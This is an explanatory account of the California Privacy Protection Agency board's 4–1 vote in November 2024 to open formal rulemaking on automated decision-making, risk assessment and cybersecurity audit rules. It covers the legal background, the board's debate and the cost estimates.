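# The November 2024 vote to open formal rulemaking on California's automated decision-making, risk assessment and cybersecurity audit rules

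## The agency, its legal mandate and the rules it had drafted

On 8 November 2024 the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency voted 4–1 to open formal rulemaking on a package of privacy regulations covering automated decision-making technology (ADMT), risk assessments, cybersecurity audits and insurance companies. Formal rulemaking is how a California agency turns a draft into binding law. The vote allowed the agency to publish its draft and collect comments, but it put nothing into force. The draft would have given Californians a right to refuse many uses of software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. The agency estimated that the regulations would cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year. The one dissenter, Alastair Mactaggart, was the chief architect of the privacy law that the agency was carrying out.

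### The agency and its mandate

California's legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) in June 2018, a few months after the public learned that the data firm Cambridge Analytica had misused the personal data of tens of millions of people. The act lets consumers find out what a business has collected about them, demand its deletion and forbid its sale. According to the California Court of Appeal in *California Privacy Protection Agency v. The Superior Court of Sacramento County* (2024), the act applies to any business that has annual revenue above $25 million, that buys, sells or shares the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or that earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing data.

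In November 2020 voters approved Proposition 24, which expanded the CCPA and created the agency to write regulations under the law and enforce it. The agency has a five-member board. The governor appoints the chair and one other member, and the Attorney General, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. According to the roll call in the agency's *Audio Transcription of Recorded Public Comment Session* (2024), the board members in November 2024 were Jennifer Urban (chair), Vinhcent Le, Drew Liebert, Mactaggart and Jeffrey Worthe.

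Proposition 24 added 15 subjects on which the agency had to adopt regulations by 1 July 2022. They include cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decision-making technology (ADMT), all covered in section 1798.185 of the Civil Code. ACLU California Action (2025) quoted the key phrases in comments to the agency. A business whose handling of personal data "presents significant risk to consumers' privacy or security" must perform a cybersecurity audit every year and submit risk assessments, with the aim of restricting or prohibiting processing whose risks outweigh its benefits. The agency must also write rules on consumers' "access and opt-out rights" when businesses use ADMT. This includes profiling, but the statute does not define the technology itself, so the agency had to write a definition. Most of the later dispute was about how broad that definition should be.

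These provisions are cited under two sets of paragraph numbers. In the agency's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023), the ADMT mandate is paragraph (a)(16), and audits and risk assessments are at (a)(15). By November 2024 the agency was citing the ADMT mandate as (a)(15), which moves audits and risk assessments to (a)(14). The numbers probably changed because of AB 3286, a 2024 statute on adjusting the CCPA's dollar amounts for inflation. Laird (2024) explains in *Agenda Item 6*, a memo from the agency's general counsel to the board, that staff had dropped their draft rule on inflation because of that statute. Some commenters kept using the old numbers into 2025.

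### The missed deadline and the Chamber's lawsuit

The agency missed its July 2022 deadline for adopting regulations and published its first proposal a week later. On 29 March 2023 the Office of Administrative Law, the state office that reviews regulations, approved rules on 12 of the 15 subjects. The other three were audits, risk assessments and ADMT. The agency promised not to enforce the law on those subjects until it had rules for them.

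The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued the next day. It asked the court to order the agency to finish the remaining rules promptly and to freeze enforcement of Proposition 24 until a year after the full set was complete. Under the statute, the regulations were due on 1 July 2022 and enforcement was to begin on 1 July 2023. The Chamber argued that voters had intended the year in between to give businesses time to prepare.

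On 30 June 2023, the day before enforcement was due to start, Judge James Arguelles of the Sacramento County Superior Court granted part of the Chamber's request in *California Chamber of Commerce v. California Privacy Protection Agency* (2023). Arguelles held that the deadline was mandatory and that voters had intended a gap between final rules and enforcement, but reasoned that delaying all enforcement until the last rule was ready would have defeated the purpose of protecting privacy. The judge therefore delayed enforcement of each regulation until 12 months after it became final, and declined to set a date for the missing ones.

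On 9 February 2024 the Court of Appeal reversed the delay. Its three judges agreed that the agency had missed a mandatory deadline but found nothing in the act that tied enforcement to the date of adoption. They said the one-year gap could just as well have been meant to give a new agency time to hire staff and set up procedures. They left the trial court to consider whether to make the agency work faster, and the law firm Littler reported that the trial court soon asked both sides for briefs on that question. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit to delay implementation of new data privacy regulations*, the California Supreme Court refused the Chamber's petition for review on 24 April 2024.

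By November 2024, the board was more than two years late in adopting rules the law required. It could debate their content but could not lawfully decide to have none. Businesses would not get an automatic one-year grace period, so any time to prepare would have to be written into the regulations.

### The drafts of 2023 and 2024

The agency published its first draft rules on audits and risk assessments in late August 2023, for discussion at the September board meeting. It published a revised audit draft that autumn, as the law blog Byte Back noted in *CPPA Publishes Revised Draft Cybersecurity Audit Regulations* (2023). It released the first ADMT draft on 27 November, and Hogan Lovells' *California proposed amendments to automated decisionmaking, risk assessment, and privacy regulations* records that this draft already contained a right to opt out and a right of access. The board gave feedback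 in December, and staff resumed work on the text.

On 8 March 2024 the board voted 3–2 to advance the revised ADMT and risk assessment drafts. Urban, Le and Worthe voted in favor, and Mactaggart and Lydia de la Torre voted against, according to IAPP's *After contentious meeting, CPPA moves AI rules forward*. Mactaggart thought the drafts would require practically every covered business to do a risk assessment, and de la Torre wanted two more months of drafting to win the whole board's support.

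Inside Privacy's *California Privacy Protection Agency Takes Next Step on New Automated Decision-Making Regulations* reported that the March vote only let staff start on the paperwork, and that the board would have to review the drafts and vote again. The law firm Alston & Bird was less exact, writing that the board had voted to advance the rules to formal rulemaking. The March vote is easy to confuse with the one in November, partly because of how lawyers reported it at the time.

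That second vote had been hoped for in July but slipped to the autumn. By then, Laird reported, the agency had received more than 1,850 pages of preliminary comments from over 100 commenters and held six days of stakeholder sessions, and the board had discussed the subjects at seven meetings. Laird recommended opening formal rulemaking at the 4 October meeting, and the board did so five weeks later. De la Torre had left the board by then, and Liebert had joined it.

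### What counted as automated decision-making

Two weeks after the vote the agency released the draft as its *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), 142 pages long. ADMT meant any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to execute a decision, to replace human decision-making or to "substantially facilitate" it. The last of these did most to widen the definition. A tool substantially facilitated a decision if a person used its output as a "key factor", for instance a score that a reviewer treated as a primary reason for saying yes or no. Having a human sign off was therefore not enough to escape the rules. (The final version of 2025 is narrower: it covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, as the law firm Wyrick Robbins explains in *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-Making Technology Regulations*.)

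Ordinary office software fell outside the definition unless a business used it to make decisions. In the draft's example, a manager who adds up employees' evaluation scores in a spreadsheet would not be using ADMT. A company would be using ADMT if it ran regressions in the same spreadsheet to find out what its best managers have in common, then promoted junior staff who share those traits.

Using ADMT did not by itself create duties under the ADMT rules. A business took them on if it used the technology in one of these ways:

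- For a significant decision, meaning one that gives or denies someone access to lending, housing, insurance, education, work or pay, healthcare, criminal justice services such as bail bonds, or essential goods such as groceries and medicine.
- For extensive profiling. This took in systematic observation of workers, students and applicants, systematic observation of public places, and profiling for behavioral advertising. The advertising part reached even ads that a company based solely on what a customer did on its own website.
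- For training, if the business used personal data to train ADMT that was capable of making significant decisions, establishing a person's identity, analyzing bodies, faces or voices, or generating deepfakes.

### One rejected applicant

Suppose a retail chain buys software that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and its recruiter interviews only the people with high scores. A woman applies, scores 41 and is rejected. Under the draft rules, the software is automated decision-making technology (ADMT) because its score was a key factor in the recruiter's choice. Hiring is also a significant decision under the rules.

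Before using the software, the chain would have had to complete a risk assessment, weighing in writing the privacy risks to applicants against the benefits to everyone concerned. The assessment had to state a specific purpose ("to improve our services" was not specific enough), the minimum data needed, the software's logic and the limits of that logic, the possible harms, and the chain's safeguards, including whether it had evaluated the software for accuracy and discrimination. A vendor that had trained the software on personal information had to give the chain the facts it needed for the assessment. If the risks outweighed the benefits, the chain could not use the software. It also had to send the agency an abridged version of the assessment, and provide the full document within 10 business days if the agency or the Attorney General asked for it.

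Many businesses that don't use automated decision-making technology (ADMT) would also have had to conduct risk assessments. The draft rules required one for selling or sharing personal information and for processing sensitive information such as health data or precise location, with an exemption for routine payroll and benefits work. Training AI could also require one, and the risk assessment rules covered more types of training than the ADMT rules because they included generative models such as large language models. Businesses would have had 24 months after the regulations took effect to assess activities already under way.

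The chain then had to give the applicant a pre-use notice before the software processed her application. The notice had to explain in plain language what the software was for, how it worked, what it would produce and what part a human would play. It also had to explain her right to opt out and her right of access, and state that the chain could not retaliate against her for using them.

If she opted out at that point, the chain could not run her application through the software. If she opted out later, the chain had 15 business days to stop, and it could not use or keep the information the software had already processed.

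That was the default, but exceptions let an employer withhold the opt-out. Under the human appeal exception, the chain could do so if it let her appeal to a qualified person who had authority to overturn the decision and had to consider any relevant information she sent in. A separate exception for hiring required no appeal. It applied if the chain needed the software to judge applicants' ability to do the job and used it only for that, had evaluated it for accuracy and discrimination (or reviewed the vendor's evaluation), and had put safeguards in place. An employer with well-tested software would presumably have used the hiring exception, leaving the applicant with neither an opt-out nor an appeal. The right to opt out was absolute only for training and behavioral advertising, so she could always have stopped the chain from using her application to train the software.

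After the rejection she still had the right of access. If she asked, and the chain verified her identity, it had to tell her the score, how it had used the score in its decision, which parameters had affected the result and how they applied to her. But she would have had to remember the notice she saw when applying. The draft required a second notice within 15 business days of an adverse decision for people such as dismissed employees and refused borrowers, but not for rejected job applicants.

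### Audits and insurance

Whether the chain also needed a yearly cybersecurity audit depended on its revenue and the data it processed, not on its hiring software. A business needed an audit if it earned at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. It also needed one if its revenue was above the CCPA's threshold and, in the previous year, it had processed either the data of 250,000 or more consumers or households or the sensitive data of 50,000 or more consumers. The first audit was due within 24 months. The auditor could be an employee, but only one who took no part in running the security program and reported to the board of directors.

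The agency's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) lists 18 components for the auditor to examine where they apply, from encryption and multi-factor authentication to disaster recovery. Each year the business had to certify to the agency that it had completed the audit. The insurance rules were shorter and required insurers to follow the CCPA for any personal data that the state's Insurance Code did not already govern.

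### From the vote to a binding rule

California's Administrative Procedure Act sets the order of events after a vote like the one in November.

1. The agency publishes a notice in the California Regulatory Notice Register, along with the draft and a statement of its reasons. It did this on 22 November 2024.
2. Anyone may comment in writing for at least 45 days. The agency initially allowed 53, until 14 January 2025, and scheduled a public hearing for that afternoon.
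3. The agency considers the comments and may revise the text.
4. If it makes substantial changes that are still related to the original proposal, it must open them to comment for at least 15 more days. It can go through this step more than once. A change that the first notice gave the public no reason to expect needs a new 45-day notice.
5. The board votes to adopt a final text, and staff respond in writing to the comments.
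6. The Office of Administrative Law reviews the file. It checks whether the agency had legal authority, showed that the rules were necessary and wrote them clearly, and it does not judge whether the policy is wise.

The agency has one year from publication of the notice to submit the finished file, as Alston & Bird explained. If it misses the deadline, it must start over with a new notice. Its first set of rules took under nine months from notice to approval. The deadline for the new package would fall in November 2025, and board members could still rewrite any part of the draft until the board adopted a final text.

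## The board's debate and the 4–1 vote

The board met in San Francisco on 8 November 2024, with most of the public joining by Zoom. The rulemaking package was item 3 on the agenda, but Urban had moved general public comment to the start of the meeting, and most speakers used it to talk about the package. The comments took about two hours. The California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript shows 25 people speaking for businesses and nine for workers, consumers or civil liberties groups.

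Business groups wanted the board to stop, or at least cut back the draft. They objected most to letting people opt out of ads that a company aims at its own customers. Many also said that the agency was regulating AI, which they considered a job for the legislature and the governor. They also cited the agency's cost estimate of $3.5 billion. Unions and consumer groups urged the board to go ahead, and several thought the draft too weak. The California Labor Federation wanted a broader definition of automated decision-making technology and a stronger right for workers to opt out. The nurses' union wanted employers to prove that such tools were safe before using them. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports described a hiring tool that rated applicants partly on whether a bookshelf was behind them in their video interviews. She added that attendance at board meetings reflects who has money to send people,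 not what Californians want.

### Urban's case for opening the rulemaking

Urban told the board that it had to decide only whether to begin the formal process. Some speakers had asked the agency to start over, but she said that the law required rules on opt-outs, risk assessments and audits, and that the agency had already faced a lawsuit for being late with them. The California Chamber of Commerce had brought that suit, yet its representative at the meeting, Ronak Daylami, asked the board not to advance the draft. The two positions are compatible if the Chamber wanted prompt but narrow rules, though they left the agency open to attack whichever way it voted.

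Urban also argued that the board could revise the text more easily after opening the rulemaking than before. She admitted that this sounded backwards, because lawyers who have practiced elsewhere tend to assume, as she once had, that a text is "pretty much baked" by the time of a hearing. But staff changed so much of the agency's first package after the first round of comments that she and another member were surprised. She considered formal rulemaking the only realistic time for changes on that scale.

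Daylami remembered that first package differently. She said the first round of comments had led to changes, but the Chamber's comments on the revised draft had led to no substantive ones. She argued that if businesses would get only one real chance to change the rules, the agency should not use it on a draft with known defects. Her objection is reasonable, because the procedure allows several rounds of revision but does not require a board to use them.

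Urban thought the high cost estimate was useful because the economists had priced a draft that was probably as broad as any the board would accept. The public could therefore comment knowing roughly the maximum cost, which would fall if members narrowed the draft. Mactaggart worried about the headline that an agency was imposing, by his reckoning, close to $2 billion in costs for risk assessments and ADMT alone. Urban's argument depends on the economists having priced the draft correctly, and Daylami said they had underestimated the cost by billions of dollars.

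### Mactaggart's dissent

Mactaggart had opposed the drafts in December, March and July. He supported the cybersecurity audit rules, which he thought were in good shape, but wanted the board to advance the package without Article 10, on risk assessments, and Article 11, on ADMT.

Mactaggart's main complaint was about scope. The draft defined artificial intelligence as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, and he said this described essentially all software. Its definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) covered any technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, which he saw as how people had used computers for 30 or 40 years. He thought such use had almost nothing to do with an algorithm that recommends firing a worker because she might get pregnant, which he called "creepy" and bad.

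Mactaggart also thought the draft went beyond the statute, which he had helped write. The law requires risk assessments for activities that pose a significant risk to privacy or security, but its paragraph on them does not mention ADMT, an omission Mactaggart said was deliberate. Ashkan Soltani, by then the agency's executive director, had been his consultant when the law was drafted and had persuaded him to leave out specific technologies because they would change. Mactaggart considered ADMT just a tool, and possibly a safer one for privacy, since software does not snoop through files as a curious employee might.

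Mactaggart was partly right about what triggered a risk assessment. The draft required one only for some uses of automated decision-making technology, such as significant decisions and extensive profiling. But under this trigger, a lender that rejected applicants using software would need an assessment, while one that rejected them by hand would not. He wanted the rules to apply regardless of how a business reached a decision, and he said this would increase privacy protection.

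Mactaggart also expected tens of thousands of multi-page assessments, mostly boilerplate, and saw "no chance" that the agency could review them. The agency had a staff of 45, according to IAPP (2024). Businesses would routinely have filed only abridged versions, which would have reduced the work but not eliminated it. That morning, Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had suggested that the agency publish the assessments so that academics and advocates could help check them.

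Mactaggart made these proposals for a narrower text:

- Require risk assessments for high-risk activities, whatever technology a business uses.
- Count a decision as significant only if it denies someone an essential service, such as a loan, and drop decisions that merely give "access to" one.
- Say which goods and services are essential. He asked whether an airline ticket or a dating app would qualify.
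- List the assessments from other jurisdictions that California would accept, so that businesses need not do the work twice.
- Require no opt-out where a human is materially involved in the decision.

He called the threat of lawsuits a red herring, arguing that much narrower rules would also satisfy the law. That is plausible, since the statute lets the agency decide most of the rules' content. But deleting Articles 10 and 11 without replacing them would not have satisfied the statute, because it required the agency to issue rules on both subjects.

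### His examples and the draft's wording

Mactaggart listed everyday software to show how broadly the draft applied. Several of his examples left out a condition. Even when software met the definition of ADMT, the draft imposed duties only if a business used it for one of the listed purposes.

He began with email and text messages, which contain personal information and help people make decisions. But someone reading an email relies on what the sender wrote, not on anything the mail program computed, so email hardly fits the definition. The California Privacy Protection Agency's proposed text also excluded spam filters, data storage, networking and "similar technologies" that play no real part in a decision. A separate trigger covered sensitive information, including the contents of people's emails and texts unless the business was the intended recipient. An employer that read its workers'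 private messages would have needed an assessment, but a shop would not have needed one just to read emails that customers had sent it.

Booking software at a restaurant or barbershop is a closer case, since it may well decide who gets a slot. The business would have needed an assessment on that ground only if a table or a haircut was an essential good or service. The draft's examples were groceries, medicine, hygiene products and fuel, so tables and haircuts probably didn't count. Few barbershops would be big enough for the CCPA to cover them anyway.

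Mactaggart's example of Excel's Solver, a tool for finding the best value in a spreadsheet, is weaker. He imagined a chain using it to decide when to open its stores, and reasoned that the chain would need an assessment because Solver was AI. But using AI did not by itself trigger an assessment. The chain might not need any personal information to set store hours, and doing so is not a decision about a particular consumer. He was drawing on the draft's example of a company that uses regressions to pick staff for promotion, but that company needed an assessment because promotion is a significant decision.

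Mactaggart's best example was delivery software. He asked whether customers of Amazon or Instacart could demand delivery without the software that organizes it. Someone buying a lamp probably could not. But the draft counted a decision as significant if it resulted in "access to" certain goods, including groceries and medicine, so software that schedules a grocery delivery was plausibly covered. The company could have refused the opt-out if it let customers appeal to a qualified human. Mactaggart argued that it would then have to build and staff an appeals process for a request that made no sense, and he did not think appeals could work at that scale.

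Mactaggart was also right that people could opt out of ads based on what they had done on a company's own website. Worthe had asked about such ads earlier in the debate, and Neelofer Shaikh, an agency attorney, answered that the draft did not ban them and only gave people a choice, much like unsubscribing from an email list. Mactaggart went too far when he included contextual ads, which are based on the page a person is viewing rather than their history. The draft's definition of behavioral advertising excluded nonpersonalized ads as long as the business did not build a profile or pass the data to a third party. He seems to have treated ads for banks or hospitals as a form of "access to" their services, which is a strained reading.

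Laird told the board that the rules' definitions and exceptions would exclude some of the examples he had heard that day. He did not say which, and he thought going through them would be a poor use of the meeting. The wording of the rules supported Laird on email, store hours and contextual ads, but it supported Mactaggart on grocery deliveries. On bookings, it was vague enough that a cautious business might have done the assessment anyway.

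### The word "solely"

Mactaggart and Urban also disagreed about where the ADMT mandate came from. Mactaggart said its language was "literally lifted" from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. He said California's provision had the same purpose, and that Colorado's privacy law likewise gave no opt-out from decisions involving humans. The draft would have allowed opt-outs even when software only assisted a person.

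Urban replied that the meaning of "solely" in Article 22 was unsettled, and that its drafters had not intended to let a company escape by pretending that a person was involved. As she understood it, the drafters of California's law had explicitly removed the word. Mactaggart could speak to what he had meant, but the statute voters enacted does not contain "solely". The omission allowed the agency to cover decisions in which humans take part, but did not require it to go as far as the draft did.

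Earlier in the day, Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, had said that token human involvement matters because companies almost always claim that their tools only make recommendations and that people have the final say. He cited ProPublica's reporting that the insurer Cigna had used an algorithm to reject in bulk claims that doctors were supposed to review. Scherer thought companies could too easily evade even the draft's test, which was based on how much weight a person gave to the software's output.

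Mactaggart's proposal was less extreme than a strict reading of "solely". It would have exempted a decision only if a human was *materially* involved, and someone who rubber-stamps a computer's output presumably is not. The main difference between his test and the draft's was in cases such as a loan officer who reads the whole file but gives most weight to a score, a decision that the draft would have covered and Mactaggart would have exempted.

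### Why not narrow the draft first?

Several members agreed by then that the draft was too broad, so Liebert asked Laird to compare the two ways of narrowing it. Le asked specifically what would happen if the board removed behavioral advertising immediately or did so later.

Laird said that if the board made the change now, staff would have to revise the supporting documents and update the economic assessment, which the Department of Finance would then take another 60 to 90 days to review. Larger changes would cause a longer delay, since the economists had spent about eight months on their work. He estimated that starting over would take six to nine months and leave the agency in the same position, with the same complaints from both sides.

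If the board opened the rulemaking first, it could be discussing changes by February 2025. Later revisions would require only an update to a form of about five pages, not a new full assessment, although the economists would still have to do the research for the update.

Mactaggart doubted that the delay would be so long. In his experience, building the model takes most of the effort in an economic analysis, and removing requirements from it is quick. Laird had acknowledged that removing a single requirement might be easier. So a modest cut would probably have required the Finance review and some weeks of work, well short of nine months. Mactaggart also had a deeper objection to the process, saying that for a year colleagues had told him to advance the text and fix it afterwards, and little had changed. When Le said that the board needed more comments before deciding what to cut, Mactaggart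 answered that "we are the Board" and that the choice was up to them.

### Why the other members voted yes

Le had served on the subcommittee that worked on the draft, and he agreed with many of Mactaggart's points. He did not want to require risk assessments for a Booking.com reservation, and he expected the board to narrow the rules so they would cost less than $3.5 billion. He explained that the text had not changed since March because businesses and consumer groups kept making opposite recommendations to the subcommittee, and he wanted everyone's comments on the record before choosing between them. He had started from a draft that favored consumers to find out which parts needed to stay. So far he had heard a lot about healthcare, housing and employment, and less about behavioral advertising or training data.

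Worthe mostly asked questions and gave no closing speech. He asked whether the agency had authority over AI and whether its work fit with the governor's executive order on AI. Le answered that the order dealt with generative AI, which was not the focus of the agency's rules. This was true of the ADMT rules, but the risk assessment rules covered training generative models. Worthe also asked why a business group that had complained for more than a year should expect the agency to be more receptive in the next six months. Laird said that staff had been preparing the legal and economic documents for the board's chosen text since March, so the text could not change during that time. Worthe took this to mean that the complaints had come at the wrong time rather than been ignored. He then asked whether the board could still remove Articles 10 and 11 after opening the rulemaking. Laird's answer,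 "Absolutely," made a yes vote much less risky.

Liebert spoke last and longest. Business groups had asked the board to leave AI to the legislature. Liebert, who had worked there for 20 years, said legislators hear thousands of bills a year and could not give these questions the time the board was giving them. He had also seen people kill bills by saying they were not quite ready. He called the risks of ADMT "profound" and complained that people could no longer get past a machine to reach a human on the phone. He promised to address the business community's concerns and reserved the right to vote against the final rules if the board did not fix the draft.

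Liebert is an attorney who spent over two decades in senior staff jobs at the California legislature, according to the official biography published by CalPrivacy, as the agency now calls itself. He was chief counsel to the Assembly Judiciary Committee for 18 years and later chief of staff to the Senate majority leader. IAPP's report wrongly described him as a former president pro tempore, the leader of the state Senate. Mike McGuire, who held that post at the time, appointed him to the board in April 2024, which may explain the error.

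### The motion and the roll call

Before the motion, Mactaggart asked to raise one more subject so nobody would think he was "entirely pro business". He attacked the campaign against Assembly Bill 3048, a failed bill that would have given people an easy way to opt out through their browsers and phones. He blamed large data companies for spreading fear about it and compared them to tobacco companies.

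Urban then proposed a motion directing staff to advance the whole package to formal rulemaking and begin the 45-day comment period. The motion also let staff edit the text to reflect the day's discussion, make it clearer or comply with the Administrative Procedure Act. Le moved it and Worthe seconded it. Nobody offered an amendment to remove Articles 10 and 11, so the board never voted separately on removing them.

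Four more business representatives criticized the draft before the vote. One of them, Leticia Garcia of the California Grocers Association, described a family with four rural stores that had saved up for a rewards program and could lose the benefit if customers opted out. Mactaggart said he would have supported opening the process with "a more, I think, appropriate size of regulation", and he thanked the staff for their work.

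Le, Liebert, Worthe and Urban voted yes, and Mactaggart voted no. The four who had also voted in March took the same sides. The margin grew from 3–2 to 4–1 because de la Torre had voted no in March and Liebert had since replaced her, as IAPP's *New member of the CPPA Board appointed* records.

After the vote, Urban asked staff to extend the comment period beyond 45 days, so that people could choose whether to write before or after the winter holidays. Laird agreed.

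## The economic assessment and its cost estimates

California requires a standardized regulatory impact assessment (SRIA) for any regulation with an economic impact above $50 million a year. Seven researchers from the consulting firm Berkeley Economic Advising and Research and California State University, Sacramento, wrote the SRIA for this package. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated that the regulations would cost California businesses $3.5 billion in the first year, assumed to be 2027, and an average of about $1 billion a year over ten years. They expected the benefits to exceed the costs from the second year on.

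### Counting the businesses

No database lists the businesses that the CCPA covers, so the economists estimated how many there are. They estimated each industry's revenue from its payroll and labor's share of its output, and concluded that 24,667 businesses had revenue above the act's threshold, by then about $28 million. For smaller firms, they picked industries whose members could plausibly buy, sell or share the data of 100,000 people, and counted every firm in them with fewer than 100 employees. That added 27,659 businesses, for a total of 52,326.

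The second number, about 27,000, is probably far too high, as the economists acknowledged. Leaving out firms with fewer than five employees would have reduced it to 5,541, but they kept the larger number to avoid understating the costs. However, they excluded every business without a physical presence in California, because state law calls for an assessment of the effect on California businesses.

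The economists also excluded the cost of anything that existing law already required, which greatly lowered their estimate for risk assessments. A full assessment usually takes several employees months to complete, but they counted only 120 hours per business, mostly for organizing and recording information. They reasoned that privacy and consumer protection laws already required businesses to weigh the same harms. At a blended wage of $56.40 an hour, they estimated that a risk assessment would cost $6,768.

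### From hours to dollars

The estimate for the ADMT rules shows how the method worked:

1. The economists assumed that a software developer would spend four to six hours a day on compliance for 60 working days, or 300 hours on average.
2. At the state's average developer wage of $91.14 an hour, this came to about $27,300 per business.
3. They didn't know how many businesses used ADMT in ways the rules covered, so they tried 25%, 50% and 100% of the 52,326. The average of the three is about 30,500 businesses.
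4. Multiplying the cost per business by the number of businesses gives $835 million.

The wage came from official statistics, but the hours and percentages were guesses. The economists based the hours on their own reading of the rules and on what industry experts told them about audits and risk assessments. The cost estimates in the three scenarios ranged from $358 million to $1.43 billion.

The audit estimate also relied on industry experts. A firm with revenue below $100 million would need 750 hours of staff time at $75 an hour, or $56,250. A firm with revenue above $1 billion would pay outside auditors $290 an hour for 1,250 hours, or $362,500. The economists reduced the estimated cost by 30% for firms that already used a recognized security framework. They expected 25,167 businesses to need an audit.

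| Part of the package | First-year cost | Cost in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.05 billion | $308–615 million |
| ADMT | $835 million | $125–250 million |
| Updates to existing CCPA rules | $369 million | none |
| Risk assessments | $207 million | $31–62 million |
| Total | $3.46 billion | $464–927 million |

The table omits the insurance rules because the economists thought those rules only restated existing law. Most of the cost of the updates came from two changes to how businesses handle requests to correct or see personal data. One let consumers confirm that a business held the right sensitive information about them, and the other made businesses trace the source of incorrect data.

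### Why the ten-year totals differ

Costs in each later year are 15–30% of the first-year costs, starting high and gradually falling. The first year plus nine years at the midpoint of that range comes to $9.7 billion, which agrees with the original total of $9.725 billion in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025).

IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules* rounds the original total to $10 billion. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary*, a form for the Department of Finance, gives $1.0 billion as the average *ongoing* cost per year, but that average includes the expensive first year. The later years average only about $0.7 billion, so adding $1.0 billion for each of them to the first-year cost would overstate the total, at $12.5 billion.

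The California Chamber of Commerce asked Michael Genest and Brad Williams of Capitol Matrix Consulting to review the assessment. A week before the November vote, Genest and Williams (2024) gave a third version of the average cost, $1.08 billion a year, in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*. That figure implies a total about a tenth too high, but their breakdown of the first-year costs matches the assessment's.

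### What the two disputed articles would have cost

Mactaggart proposed deleting the articles on ADMT and risk assessments, which would have saved $1.04 billion in the first year, or 30% of the total, by the economists' main estimate. At the November meeting he cited $1.4 billion and "close to $2 billion". He may have been using the high scenario, which assumes that every covered business uses ADMT for a regulated purpose. In that scenario the ADMT rules cost $1.43 billion, and the two articles together cost almost $1.8 billion. The economists used the average rather than these upper estimates.

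Most of the cost came from the audits, which Mactaggart supported. One alternative in the assessment would have limited the audits to businesses with revenue above $100 million and those that earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data. It would have saved $0.98 billion in the first year, nearly as much as deleting both articles.

### Were the costs too low?

Genest and Williams pointed out that the economists had counted wages but not payroll taxes, health insurance, pensions or overtime, and that $150 an hour seemed low for an outside auditor. Raising all pay rates by 30% would add more than $1 billion to the estimate. The point about benefits is sound, but it applies only to a company's own staff, because the economists had already doubled the staff rate to cover an outside firm's overhead and profit. Applying the 30% increase only to company staff adds about $0.7 billion.

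They also objected to leaving out businesses based outside California, whose costs they thought could add several billion dollars. These businesses would have to comply if they met the CCPA's thresholds, and some might stop selling to Californians. The economists had a legal reason to exclude them, but leaving them out means the $3.5 billion is not the whole cost of the rules.

Their best criticism is that the economists did not separately estimate the cost of running a human process alongside the automated one. After a business builds its opt-out page, someone has to receive the requests and decide those cases without the software. The economists estimated the setup cost and assumed that later years would cost a fixed share of it. The draft's exceptions would have spared many businesses from offering an opt-out, though handling appeals to a human also takes staff.

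Genest and Williams were less convincing on innovation. They wrote that the assessment had failed to address the subject, but it has a short section on innovation, with the general claim that regulated firms tend to invest in new products. They also cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI could raise global output by 7%, and argued that slowing the adoption of ADMT even slightly could cost California tens of billions of dollars a year. But generative AI and ADMT are different categories, and Genest and Williams did not estimate how much adoption the rules would prevent.

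Urban's $3.5 billion figure was only a rough ceiling, because the economists counted too many small firms but probably underestimated the work each business would have to do.

### The benefits and an arithmetical error

The economists put a dollar value on only one benefit, a reduction in cybercrime from audits and risk assessments. They thought most of the benefits, such as less discrimination and more control over personal data, could not be quantified. The totals therefore include the costs of the automated decision-making rules but none of their benefits, so they cannot be used to judge whether those rules were worth having.

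To estimate the savings from preventing cybercrime, Behnke and colleagues took the losses that Californians had reported to the FBI from seven kinds of crime, including data breaches, identity theft and ransomware, and projected them forward. They multiplied the result by five because the FBI had found that only about 20% of one ransomware group's victims reported the crime. They then assumed that the regulations would prevent 12.6% of the losses. This method gave an estimated benefit of $1.5 billion in 2027, from projected reported losses of $2.4 billion, and $66.3 billion in 2036, from projected reported losses of $105.2 billion.

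Genest and Williams found a mistake in the projection. Losses from business email compromise, a scam in which criminals use a hacked email account to redirect payments, rose about 4.6-fold between 2016 and 2023. The economists who made the projection divided the total percentage increase by eight to get 45% a year, then compounded that rate. But 45% growth compounded over those seven years would have meant a 13-fold rise. The correct rate is about 24%. For corporate data breaches, it is 30%, not 66%.

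With the correct rates, reported losses in 2036 fall from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion. Genest and Williams estimated the resulting benefit at $6.7 billion, although their inputs give $5.8 billion. Either figure is about a tenth of the original estimate but still far more than the 2036 compliance cost, which would be around $0.5 billion. The correction alone therefore does not show that the regulations' costs exceed their benefits.

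The more important figure, 12.6%, comes from an IBM survey in which data breaches cost organizations with a high level of noncompliance $560,000 more than the average. The survey compares existing organizations and does not show how much crime a new audit requirement would prevent. The economists cited a study linking good audits to more mature management of security risks. Genest and Williams replied that the same study had found no evidence of fewer successful attacks, which is the outcome the estimate depended on.

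They also noticed that the economists had treated existing law differently when estimating costs and benefits. The economists gave risk assessments a low cost because businesses were supposedly doing most of the work already, yet still expected them to bring large new savings. The cost estimate was based on about 30,500 businesses doing risk assessments, while the benefit estimate was based on all 52,326. The estimated benefit in 2027 from audits alone was $734 million, about half the published figure.

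### Jobs, output and state revenue

The economists entered these costs and benefits into the BEAR model, a simulation of how changes in one part of California's economy affect prices, investment and employment in the rest. They compared the results with a baseline that followed the Department of Finance's forecasts for the state without the new regulations.

The model projected $31 billion less investment, $27 billion less gross state product and 98,000 fewer jobs in the first year. The economists explained that businesses cut investment sharply when compliance costs reduce their profits. The job figure is a shortfall against expected growth, not a forecast of layoffs, and amounts to less than half a percent of employment.

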